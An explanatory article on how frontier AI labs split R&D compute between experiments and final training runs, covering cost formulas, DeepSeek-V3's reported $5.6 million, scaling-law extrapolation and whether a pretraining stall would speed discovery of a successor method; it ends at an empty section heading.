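# Experiment compute and final training runs in the budgets of frontier AI labs

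## How a frontier AI lab uses its compute

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Apart from people, they most need computing power (compute), which comes from data centres full of specialised chips. Labs have two broad uses for compute: developing models, which is called R&D compute, and running trained models for customers, which is usually called inference compute. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a data release from the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after using more for R&D in 2024.

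Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs, meaning the runs that directly produced released models, took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The rest went to experiment compute, which includes small tests, rehearsals for large runs, failed runs, models that were never released, and the generation of artificial training data. This split matters for predicting what will happen to AI progress if ever-larger training runs stop yielding improvements.

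### Operations, chip-hours and dollars

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

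Nvidia's H100, the industry's standard reference chip, peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in a common training format. Real workloads don't sustain that speed because the arithmetic units have to wait for data to travel from memory and between chips. The fraction of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections.

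Money enters through rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and pay cloud companies for the rest, at a price that Epoch AI put between $1.50 and $3 per H100-hour in 2024. The formula that Denain and Wu used ties the three units together:

cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The division converts operations into chip-hours, since an hour has 3,600 seconds, and the price converts chip-hours into dollars. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, took 2.1 million H100-hours. That comes to $4.2 million at $2 an hour, and about $3.2 million or $6.3 million at the ends of the price range. Chip-hours can also be converted back into operations. At peak speed, 2.1 million hours would yield 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so at 30% utilisation, which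 is a guess, the run performed about 2.2 × 10²⁴. At 15% the count would be half as large.

An estimate in dollars probably overstates experiments' share of the arithmetic operations a lab performs, because experiments use chips less fully than final training runs do. Denain and Wu point out that final runs keep their chips busy, while experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. If a final run reaches 40% utilisation and a batch of experiments reaches 20%, the experiments perform half as many operations per dollar of chip rental. The dollar estimate is still a fair guide to how a lab divides its chip time.

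The usual unit for a lab's total capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100, which allows older and newer chips to be added together. OpenAI reported a fleet of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimated at roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.2 million. In theory, such a fleet could supply the 2.1 million H100-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b in a little over an hour. In practice, a single run could not use every chip, and gpt-oss-120b is small compared with a flagship model, but the comparison gives some idea of how much capacity a large lab has for other work. Epoch AI says one million H100-equivalents could support dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

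### From first idea to released model

A new model starts from proposed improvements, such as a different architecture or a cleaner mix of data. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers then design each improvement, write evaluations to measure it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run.

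Labs run early tests on small models to save money. Many of these tests are ablations, experiments that change or remove one component to measure its effect. Others are used to fit a scaling law, a curve that predicts how performance will change as models and data grow. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) fitted such a law with more than 450 runs, which it estimates took about 3,000 GPU-hours. At the paper's assumed rate of $2 an hour, that is $6,000, though it also gives a rough total of around $10,000. The single training run for gpt-oss-120b took 700 times as many GPU-hours.

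Techniques that work in a small model do not always work in a large one, so labs repeat promising tests on increasingly large models. The largest of these tests are derisking runs, which labs use to look for problems before they start a final training run. Epoch AI does not count derisking runs in the cost of the final run.

The final training run has two parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of data. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and reasoning, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Until late 2024, most language models received about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

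Few developers publish the GPU-hours used in each stage of training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a total of about 53,200 GPU-hours for a model built around Indian languages. About 35,100 of these went to continued pretraining (further pretraining of an existing model), 17,200 to fine-tuning on worked examples, and only 763 to the reinforcement learning run. A frontier lab that pretrains from scratch would have different proportions. The total excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, ablations, experimental branches and the use of models for translation. It therefore covers the final training run but not experiment compute, and understates the compute used to develop the model by an unknown amount.

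After releasing a model, a lab uses inference compute to answer customers' requests, which is called serving. Labs also run trained models internally to write synthetic training data, to produce the attempts scored in reinforcement learning and, more recently, to do routine research tasks. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices outside customers pay. This internal use counts as R&D compute because it goes into developing models, even though the chips are doing inference.

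Experiment compute is R&D compute minus the final training runs of released models. The final-run share is spending on final training runs divided by total spending on R&D compute over the same period. Because experiment compute is calculated by subtraction, it includes both ten-dollar ablations and flagship-sized models that a lab trains for months and then shelves. A lab with a very high figure for experiment compute may be searching widely for new methods, or it may have had an expensive failure with its old one.

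### Stalls, successors and overhangs

A pretraining stall is a period in which larger pretraining runs no longer bring gains that labs think worth their cost. This can happen even while scaling still works, if spending the money elsewhere brings larger gains. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a partial example. Epoch AI judged that it probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got better returns from post-training a smaller model. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of improved post-training could match an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was still on course to grow that year.

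Epoch AI expected larger training runs to return soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international team of experts, found that more compute for initial training still makes models better, although improvements increasingly come from post-training. A full stall has not happened so far.

A successor paradigm is a method of building AI that replaces scaled-up pretraining as the main source of progress. With the training techniques behind the reasoning models that appeared around September 2024, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. It also took much less additional compute, because post-training had used so little before. But reasoning models are at most a partial successor, because each one still starts as a pretrained model and so still requires the compute for pretraining.

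A hardware overhang is installed computing capacity that would allow a sudden jump in capability once someone finds a better method. One has been measured in chess. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 purpose-built chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes a 2019 experiment that limited the search of a modern chess program, Stockfish 8, to what slower machines could manage. The experiment estimated that the program would have reached Kasparov's level on a desktop PC from 1994. By this estimate, ordinary hardware was good enough three years before Deep Blue's victory, but no good enough program existed for it. At its widest, the gap between old and new programs was equivalent to two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

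Writers on AI use the word "overhang" in two ways. *Hardware overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, is about hardware for running systems: if there is plenty when the software arrives, the first powerful system soon has many copies, but if hardware is still expensive, such systems stay rare for a time. *Cruxes for overhang*, also by AI Impacts, is about how far and how fast leading labs could raise their systems' capabilities, especially with larger training runs. Both senses matter after a new method is discovered, because the lab has to train a system with it before anyone can run copies.

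### The argument from a stall to a faster discovery

With these terms in place, the argument about a pretraining stall is short:

1. Most R&D compute already goes to experiments, not to final training runs.
2. In a pretraining stall, labs would move more of their capacity into experiments that run in parallel.
3. More parallel experiments bring a successor paradigm sooner.

On this argument, a pretraining stall would help labs find a remedy for it sooner. Strictly, this conclusion needs only the claims about reallocation and parallel search. The current division of compute lends it some support, because a lab that already uses most of its R&D compute for experiments has the staff and software to run more of them. But that division also weakens the argument, because a lab that uses less compute for final training runs frees less by giving them up.

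A small piece of evidence suggests that a lab can readily move compute to other uses when one is restricted. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security environments. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. But a security restriction on one model for one week is very different from a stall, and the chips went to other models, not necessarily to the search for new methods.

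AI Impacts doubts that labs can trade growth in training compute for faster algorithmic progress at all. Research labour may not transfer easily from one to the other, and if a lab could have made much faster algorithmic progress, it is unclear why it was not already doing so. A defender of the argument can reply that if scaling stalls, experiments that were a poor use of chips while it worked may become the best use left. That explains why labs would run more experiments, but the extra ones might still find little. Some discoveries require a sequence of tests, each building on the result of the last, so running a hundred at once helps little.

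If discovery stays slow, safety researchers get longer to study models of roughly known ability, and governments get longer to prepare. If the argument holds, though, the pause could be short and end in a sharp jump, because data centres would have kept growing until the new method arrived. Epoch AI noticed a mild form of this in 2025, when construction continued while training runs grew more slowly, which left more compute available relative to the size of each run. AI Impacts compares two years' progress spread over two years with no progress for two years and then all of it at once. The sudden version seems worse to AI Impacts, since time for safety work is most valuable when systems are close to being very dangerous.

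Its analysis concerns legal caps on training compute, however, where labs already know what they would do with larger runs and are waiting for permission. In a stall, nobody has found the method yet, so the size of any jump depends on how well a new method works at a scale where no one has used it. Even with a familiar method, AI Impacts expects a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better for a lab that did one of 10²⁷ the year before. A lab with a new method and many idle chips would still need to gain that experience.

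## What a final training run is and how its cost is calculated

A final training run covers the pretraining and post-training that directly produced a released model. One test is whether the weights (parameter values) from a piece of training carry over into the released model. A small trial that persuades a lab to adopt a new architecture may matter a great deal to the result, but it counts as an experiment because the lab discards its weights.

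### Counting rules for unclear cases

Labs often build several releases on one pretrained model. Denain and Wu count the cost of that base model once, then add only the cost of the extra training for each later version. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a general-purpose model called V3 in December 2024 and, a month later, R1, a reasoning model built on the same base. By DeepSeek's account, V3 cost about $5.6 million, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives $294,000 for the additional training behind R1. Together, the two final runs cost about $5.9 million. Counting the base twice would give $11.4 million.

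The same rule applies when a lab adds post-training months later, so only the new training counts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 H100s to make Olmo 3.1. That added 113,000 chip-hours, or $226,000 at $2 an hour. Closed labs rarely give such details, so Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's later updates of GPT-4o ranged from 1% to 100% of the compute used to train the original base model.

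A published training cost can look small because it covers only a late stage. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, but this covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. It excludes the cost of the older model that M1 started from and of the continued pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens.

Hardware faults are harder to classify. When a long run crashes, the lab normally restarts it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Epoch AI's definition has no explicit rule for this, but the question about surviving weights suggests that the lost time counts as part of the final run if the lab resumes from a checkpoint. If the lab starts again from scratch instead, the first attempt was a failed run and counts as experiment compute.

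Crashes and other slowdowns added roughly a quarter to the chip-hours used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues measured, pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 780,000 chip-hours, but the durations they report work out to about 980,000.

Denain and Wu exclude synthetic data from the final run, even if a lab generates the data for one particular model. Not all developers follow this convention. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes 5,000 chip-hours (only about $10,000) for creating fine-tuning data in its training cost, but DeepSeek's figure for V3 leaves out the cost of generating some of V3's training data with an early version of R1. The attempts that a model generates during its own reinforcement learning do count toward the final run, because generating them is part of the training.

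The compute used to train a shelved model counts as experiment compute until the lab releases the model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that labs use some of their extra chips for larger models that are not ready yet or that need more than one try. If the lab later releases such a model, its training counts as final-run compute instead, and the final-run share rises even though the compute used is the same. The term "released" is a little vague. Epoch AI counted OpenAI's o3 from its preview in December 2024, while Denain and Wu omit models that companies served directly to customers without a public release. They doubt that this omission changes much.

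### Costing a run from chips and hours

The simpler costing method needs three quantities:

cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

One way to estimate the cost of a final training run is to multiply the number of chips the lab reserves by the elapsed hours, including stoppages, and by the hourly rental price per chip at the time of training. Epoch AI used this method for GPT-4.5 because it had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations. The evidence on cluster size came from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and from a third-party estimate. Training probably ran from May to September 2024.

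| | Low | Geometric midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the low and high values. It suits quantities whose estimates might be off by some factor, because it is the same factor above the low value as it is below the high value.

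The two outer columns exaggerate the uncertainty. Epoch AI chose each low value as a 10th percentile and each high value as a 90th, and all three estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. If the three errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the 10th to 90th percentile range for the cost is about $205 million to $750 million. Cluster size accounts for half of the remaining variance, so a better count of the chips would narrow the range most. Even $750 million is only about 15% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

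The hourly chip price used in a cost estimate has to match the date of the training run and the kind of buyer. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of AI research assistants for scientists, found that H100s rented for about $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist providers in September 2026, and for $6.98 on Microsoft's public price list. At that list price, GPT-4.5's 185 million chip-hours would cost $1.3 billion. Large labs negotiate long contracts and pay much less.

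### Costing a run from its operations

Outsiders often know more about a model's size and training data than about its cluster. They can estimate the number of operations from these, convert it into chip-hours using a chip's peak speed and utilisation, and multiply by an hourly price as before. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a geometric midpoint of 2.2 × 10²⁵. On H100s at 30% utilisation, which is a guess, the midpoint comes to 21 million chip-hours, or $42 million at $2 an hour. The ends of the range give $19 million and $94 million.

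Most of the difficulty comes from utilisation. Ettinger and colleagues measured 41% utilisation for their larger model while training ran smoothly, but the average over all the hours of pretraining was about 33%. An estimate that assumes 41% therefore omits the time lost to crashes, which the first method includes automatically.

The peak and the utilisation figure also have to be for the same number format. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 processes at up to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about one and a half times its 16-bit peak. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, which implies a utilisation of 23% against the 8-bit peak or 35% against the 16-bit peak. Using either utilisation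 with its own peak gives the right cost, $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour, but combining 23% with the 16-bit peak gives $8.1 million, which is too high.

The cost of reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate, because the chips spend much of the time generating attempts, which uses their arithmetic units poorly. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, and switching from the geometric midpoint of the first range to that of the second triples the estimated cost. R1 is a rare case where such an estimate can be checked. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that R1's training beyond the V3 base cost about $1 million, and warned that it had guessed the number of attempts per training step. DeepSeek later disclosed about 147,000 chip-hours, which at $2 an hour is the $294,000 in the press reports, so Epoch AI's estimate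 was more than three times too high.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours to train V3, including 2.664 million for pretraining. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that this figure excludes "costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*). The dollar amount is also hypothetical because DeepSeek did not rent the servers, as Data Center Dynamics points out.

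Few people outside the field paid attention until R1 appeared. On 27 January 2025, McKenna reported in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* that DeepSeek's new model was "developed in just two months for under $6 million", or 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent developing its reasoning model o1. V3's pretraining took roughly two months, but its development took much longer. DeepSeek had introduced one of V3's main components, a memory-saving form of attention, in a model released in May 2024. The $6 million was also the cost of V3's final run, not the cost of R1, the model that rivalled o1.

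Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, erasing a record $589 billion in market value (Insurance Journal, 2026). Kahn (2025) in Fortune attributed the fall to the low reported cost of training DeepSeek's models. Labs need most of their chips for work other than final runs, so the low cost of a final run doesn't mean they will need far fewer chips. Investors apparently reasoned that if a leading model costs $6 million, labs will buy far fewer from Nvidia. The shares regained part of the loss the next day, and a year later Insurance Journal judged that the idea of cheap AI development had so far been largely a mirage.

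Some sceptics made the opposite mistake and accused DeepSeek of hiding the true cost of the run. Epoch AI checked the reported hours against the model's size and data, much as above, and found them plausible, if anything a little high. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the $6 million figure "wrong" and likened citing it to mistaking one item in a bill of materials for the cost of the whole product. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but DeepSeek never claimed the figure was the whole cost.

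V3's final run was still cheap compared with others. Meta's Llama 3 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3. Amodei said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which would make V3 several times cheaper. He runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls on chips, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, though he accepted the $6 million figure.

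### Marginal, development and capital cost

People misunderstood the cost of DeepSeek-V3 because they treated different kinds of cost as one. The marginal cost is the cost of repeating the final run once the method is known and the chips are available. The full development cost also includes the experiments, failed attempts and evaluations that led to the method and, in some accounts, the staff. The capital cost is the price of buying the hardware, which can be used for other work after the run.

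*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates all three for GPT-4. It charges each run for the value its hardware lost during the run, assuming a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year. At that rate, a $30,000 chip costs about $1.10 an hour, not counting servers, networking and electricity. Estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average, so the two columns below are not directly comparable.

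| | GPT-4, by loss of hardware value | DeepSeek-V3, at rental prices |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $40 million | $5.6 million |
| Compute for the whole development | $90 million | $17–28 million |
| Buying the hardware used for the run | $800 million | about $60 million |

The development figure for V3 is based on Interconnects' guess that pretraining experiments used two to four times as much compute as the reported run. The hardware figure covers the 2,048 chips at an assumed $30,000 each and excludes servers and networking. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's whole fleet had around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and that the company spent $1.6 billion on servers. Amodei valued that many chips at about $1 billion.

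If the guess about V3 is right, the final run took 20% to 33% of the compute used to develop that model. Cottier and colleagues assumed that total development compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, which puts the final run's share at 25% to 83%, but they based this on older models such as GPT-3. Both ranges are well above the tenth that Epoch AI found for OpenAI in 2024. This may be partly because the ranges cover the development of a single model, while a lab's annual R&D compute also includes shelved models and research that led to no release.

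The final run's share of spending should be calculated without the capital cost of servers. V3's $5.6 million is 0.35% of the $1.6 billion cost of DeepSeek's servers, but the servers last for years and have other uses. DeepSeek also serves customers with them and shares them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, which uses them for trading.

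## What experiments are for and why they come before a final run

A lab uses cheaper runs to settle as many choices as it can before it trains a flagship model. It can't find the best way to train the flagship by training it repeatedly with different settings, because each attempt could take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At Anthropic, a team called Science of Scaling does this work. According to *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Air Street Press interview with the team's leader, Ted Moskovitz, useful results go to the people who decide on the big training runs, so that they face less uncertainty when they commit the compute.

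### The kinds of experiment

Ablations, which test a single change such as a new way of cleaning the data, are the cheapest kind of experiment. An H100 at 30% utilisation performs about 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on 1.7 billion tokens, so a lab can try an idea at a very small scale for about $2. Repeating the test on larger models quickly raises the cost, because a model with ten times the parameters needs 100 times the compute if it is also trained on ten times the data.

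A scaling law fitted to a series of small runs predicts how good a model would be with far more compute. The academic series mentioned earlier cost about $10,000 at most, but fitting and checking a law at industrial scale costs on the order of a million dollars, according to *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026).

Hyperparameters are settings that a lab chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and the batch size (how much data each step uses). Tuning them means training the same model many times, which can easily take more compute than the run that uses the chosen settings. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, tuned the training of a one-billion-parameter model with 11 pretraining runs and a set of runs on long documents. The tuning took 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 11 times as much as one run with the chosen settings. They then reused the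 settings for a second architecture without more tuning.

Labs use derisking runs, the largest planned tests, to check whether all the chosen changes work together on the hardware and software they plan to use. They rarely publish the size of these runs.

Labs often test reinforcement learning on a smaller pretrained model first. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek tried its method on a model with 30 billion parameters before training R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 about 20 times the size of that smaller model. Training R1-Zero took 512 chips about 198 hours.

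Labs can use synthetic data in both experiments and final runs, though generating it isn't itself a test. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one. Generating a trillion tokens with a model like DeepSeek-V3 would therefore take about 7 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of V3's pretraining compute. The share of chip-hours would be higher, because utilisation is lower during generation.

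Labs use evaluation to find out whether a change helped. Measuring how well a model predicts text kept out of its training data takes little compute, but tests that require long answers take more. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each of 1,000 test problems after every 100 training steps. It wrote 76,800 answers for training over the same 100 steps, so evaluation added about a fifth to the number of answers. Evaluation also takes staff time. In the interview *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, favoured separate teams for writing evaluations and improving models, so that nobody has a reason to write easy tests.

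Failed runs and unreleased models are counted as experiments only after the fact. Hugging Face, which hosts and trains open models, describes in *The Smol Training Playbook* how it restarted the training run for SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens. The model has three billion parameters, so the abandoned attempt took about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than Wang and colleagues' whole search. Small projects also discard a lot of work. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper about a variant of the usual architecture, lists 3,700 GPU-hours for the main experiments it reports and about 7,000 for exploratory ones it leaves out.

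### From small runs to a commitment

To plan a large run, labs commonly train small models at several compute budgets, fit a curve to the results and extend it. Wang and colleagues have published a version of this procedure with five budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. At each budget they train models of several sizes. Because the total compute is fixed, larger models get fewer tokens, and an intermediate size usually has the lowest loss (the model's average error in predicting text). With six sizes, and 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each, the procedure takes 480 runs and 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. This is less than a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4o, and would cost about $26,000 on H100s at 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

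The researchers then fit a formula to the lowest losses. A simple one is:

L(C) = L∞ + a × (C ÷ 10¹⁸)^−γ

Here C is compute and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The values a and γ determine how far the loss starts above that limit and how quickly it falls.

In an invented example, a lab's best models at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP have losses of 3.40, 3.00 and 2.70. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.30, which is three quarters as much. If this ratio holds, the next tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.225, to 2.475. All the gains beyond 10²⁰ FLOP then add up to 0.90, so L∞ is 2.70 − 0.90 = 1.80. In the fitted curve, a is 3.40 − 1.80 = 1.60, and γ is 0.125 because 10^−0.125 is about 0.75.

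Suppose a researcher proposes a new architecture with losses of 3.300, 2.940 and 2.688 at the same budgets. Each tenfold increase in budget yields 70% of the previous gain, which gives L∞ = 2.10 and a = 1.20.

| Compute (FLOP) | Current method | New architecture | Lead of the new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸, measured | 3.400 | 3.300 | 0.100 |
| 10¹⁹, measured | 3.000 | 2.940 | 0.060 |
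| 10²⁰, measured | 2.700 | 2.688 | 0.012 |
| 10²¹, predicted | 2.475 | 2.512 | −0.037 |
| 10²⁵, predicted | 2.014 | 2.199 | −0.185 |

The new architecture wins every test the lab has run, but the curves cross at about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and it loses at every larger budget. Its shrinking lead in those tests is a warning sign that a lab would miss if it tested only at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. If the current method's third loss had been 2.71 instead of 2.70, the same calculation would give a loss 0.025 higher at 10²¹ and 0.085 higher at 10²⁵. The difference at 10²⁵ is almost half of the predicted gap between the two methods.

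Labs therefore test promising changes at increasing scale instead of relying on one long extrapolation. They train a few models somewhat beyond the fitted range, compare the results with the predictions, and drop the candidates whose lead disappears. Successive halving, a formal version of this process, discards the weaker half in each round. When Wang and colleagues trained models with up to about ten times the largest budget used in their fit, the losses were within 0.5% of the predictions. But GPT-4o's estimated compute is still more than 20,000 times that of their largest test. A frontier lab has to cover much of that gap with its own larger tests, and finally with derisking runs.

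In the last step, managers decide how to allocate compute. Chen said OpenAI gives large blocks of compute to a small number of bets, perhaps three to five for each research organisation, and leaves managers a flexible pool for other ideas. Each round of allocation is also a chance to check whether compute and people are assigned to the right work.

### Why small tests mislead

Poor tuning is a common reason that small experiments mislead. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations of hyperparameters at each size. The law was visible but imprecise with 64 combinations, and became accurate only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to hyperparameters than larger ones. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best result for a 4-million-parameter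 model, compared with 28% for a 134-million-parameter model. A new method can therefore win a small test just because the hyperparameters happened to suit it.

Long extrapolations are risky even after careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues repeated their fits with different samples of runs and got very different values for L∞, the number that determines the comparison at very large scale. They then tested whether transformers, the standard architecture for language models, work better with normalisation layers before or after each block of computation. These layers keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". Their tests used only about as much compute as five runs of a one-billion-parameter model, and "before" did better at the sizes they tested. The fitted curves predicted that "after" would eventually win if each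 design had its own L∞, but that "before" would stay ahead if both shared the same value. They sensibly chose "before" because it was easier to tune and did better where they had data, but the curves alone could not settle the question.

A large run may also differ from the small ones in more than size. Wang and colleagues fitted their curves to models trained on roughly 10 tokens per parameter, then trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 130. The fitted law overestimated the loss by about 1% on average, and the learning rate they eventually chose was 3.6 times the predicted best. A 1% error is large enough to hide which settings are best, because all 11 pretraining runs in that search finished within 1% of the lowest loss. More generally, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows that loss curves at finite budgets depart from a pure power law in ways that depend on the mixture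 of training data, which labs often change partway through a large run.

In experiments that change the training data, there is also the problem that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more capable model. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have similar abilities, but this holds only if the training data stay the same. Many benchmarks are too erratic in small models to use instead of loss.

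Chen says that scaling laws have held over almost ten orders of magnitude. That is compatible with these failures, because a broad trend can hold even if its forecasts are too imprecise to rank two methods that differ by 1%.

### A documented search for a recipe

Labs seldom publish how much compute they used to find a method, but Khatri and colleagues did for a study carried out largely at Meta. They wanted to know which versions of reinforcement learning keep improving as compute grows, and tested most of them on an 8-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems. The study used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200, a newer chip than the H100. The largest single run took 100,000 of those hours, at most a quarter of the total.

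Their measure was the pass rate, the share of correct answers, which can't rise above 100%. They therefore fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the method approaches, M is the compute that yields half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, roughly the value for the final recipe, the model achieves 80% of the total gain with twice M of compute and 99% with ten times M.

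The researchers first tested individual design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours, because some choices made training unstable beyond that. They then combined the best ones and ran 16,000-chip-hour tests, each reversing one choice, fitting the curve to the first 8,000 chip-hours and checking it against the rest. Finally, they trained for 100,000 chip-hours, and the curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest.

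Computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling substantially, from 0.52 to 0.61, and so did using a different formula for updating the weights. Many other popular techniques mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. When the researchers reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly moved, even for some choices that had mattered a lot earlier. The ceilings of three repeats of the same run differed by about 0.02, so smaller differences could be chance.

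They also found real cases of the reversal shown in the worked example. Small batches looked better early in training, but larger ones overtook them. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final performance. A lab that stopped these tests early would have chosen the wrong setting in both.

The curves predicted the long runs well, but the forecasts extended to only two to three times the compute used to fit the curves. The finished recipe also combines only existing methods. The 400,000 chip-hours therefore went into making a known approach more dependable, which is useful but quite different from finding a successor to it.

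### Preparing GPT-4.5

OpenAI staff discussed in a video how they prepared GPT-4.5, whose final run cost an estimated $390 million. The project began about two years earlier, when they knew a large new cluster was coming. According to Deciphr AI's notes on the video, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, they were working on the model about a year before the training run started. In that time they did "a number of very large de-risking runs", as quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated excerpts.

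Hamamoto (2026) reports in *Behind GPT-4.5* that the GPT-4.5 team started from GPT-4's configuration, which they knew to be stable, then added features one at a time and checked that each still helped as the scale grew. Six to nine months before the run, the machine learning and systems teams began designing the model and its computing setup together. OpenAI had to spread the training over several clusters because no single one was big enough. The team measured progress by the model's loss on OpenAI's internal code, which could not have been in the training data because it isn't public.

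The rehearsals did not find every problem. Staff said they almost always start a large run with some unresolved, because waiting for every fix would delay it too long. During GPT-4.5's training, a fault crashed the run once every hundred or thousand steps. When the engineers voted on the likely cause, the fewest votes went to the correct one, a bug in the simple summation function of PyTorch, a widely used software library. Fixing it also removed several other faults that had looked unrelated. Early in the run, the projected time to completion was around two years, but it fell as the team solved such problems.

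None of these accounts gives the compute used for the derisking runs. OpenAI needed those runs because it was preparing for a larger pretraining run. If pretraining stalled and a lab gave up large pretraining runs, it would no longer need the derisking runs for them either, so it could move more compute to other research than the final run's share suggests. But the lab would need new scaling curves and derisking runs before it could safely train a flagship model with a successor paradigm.

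### Released trials and research agents

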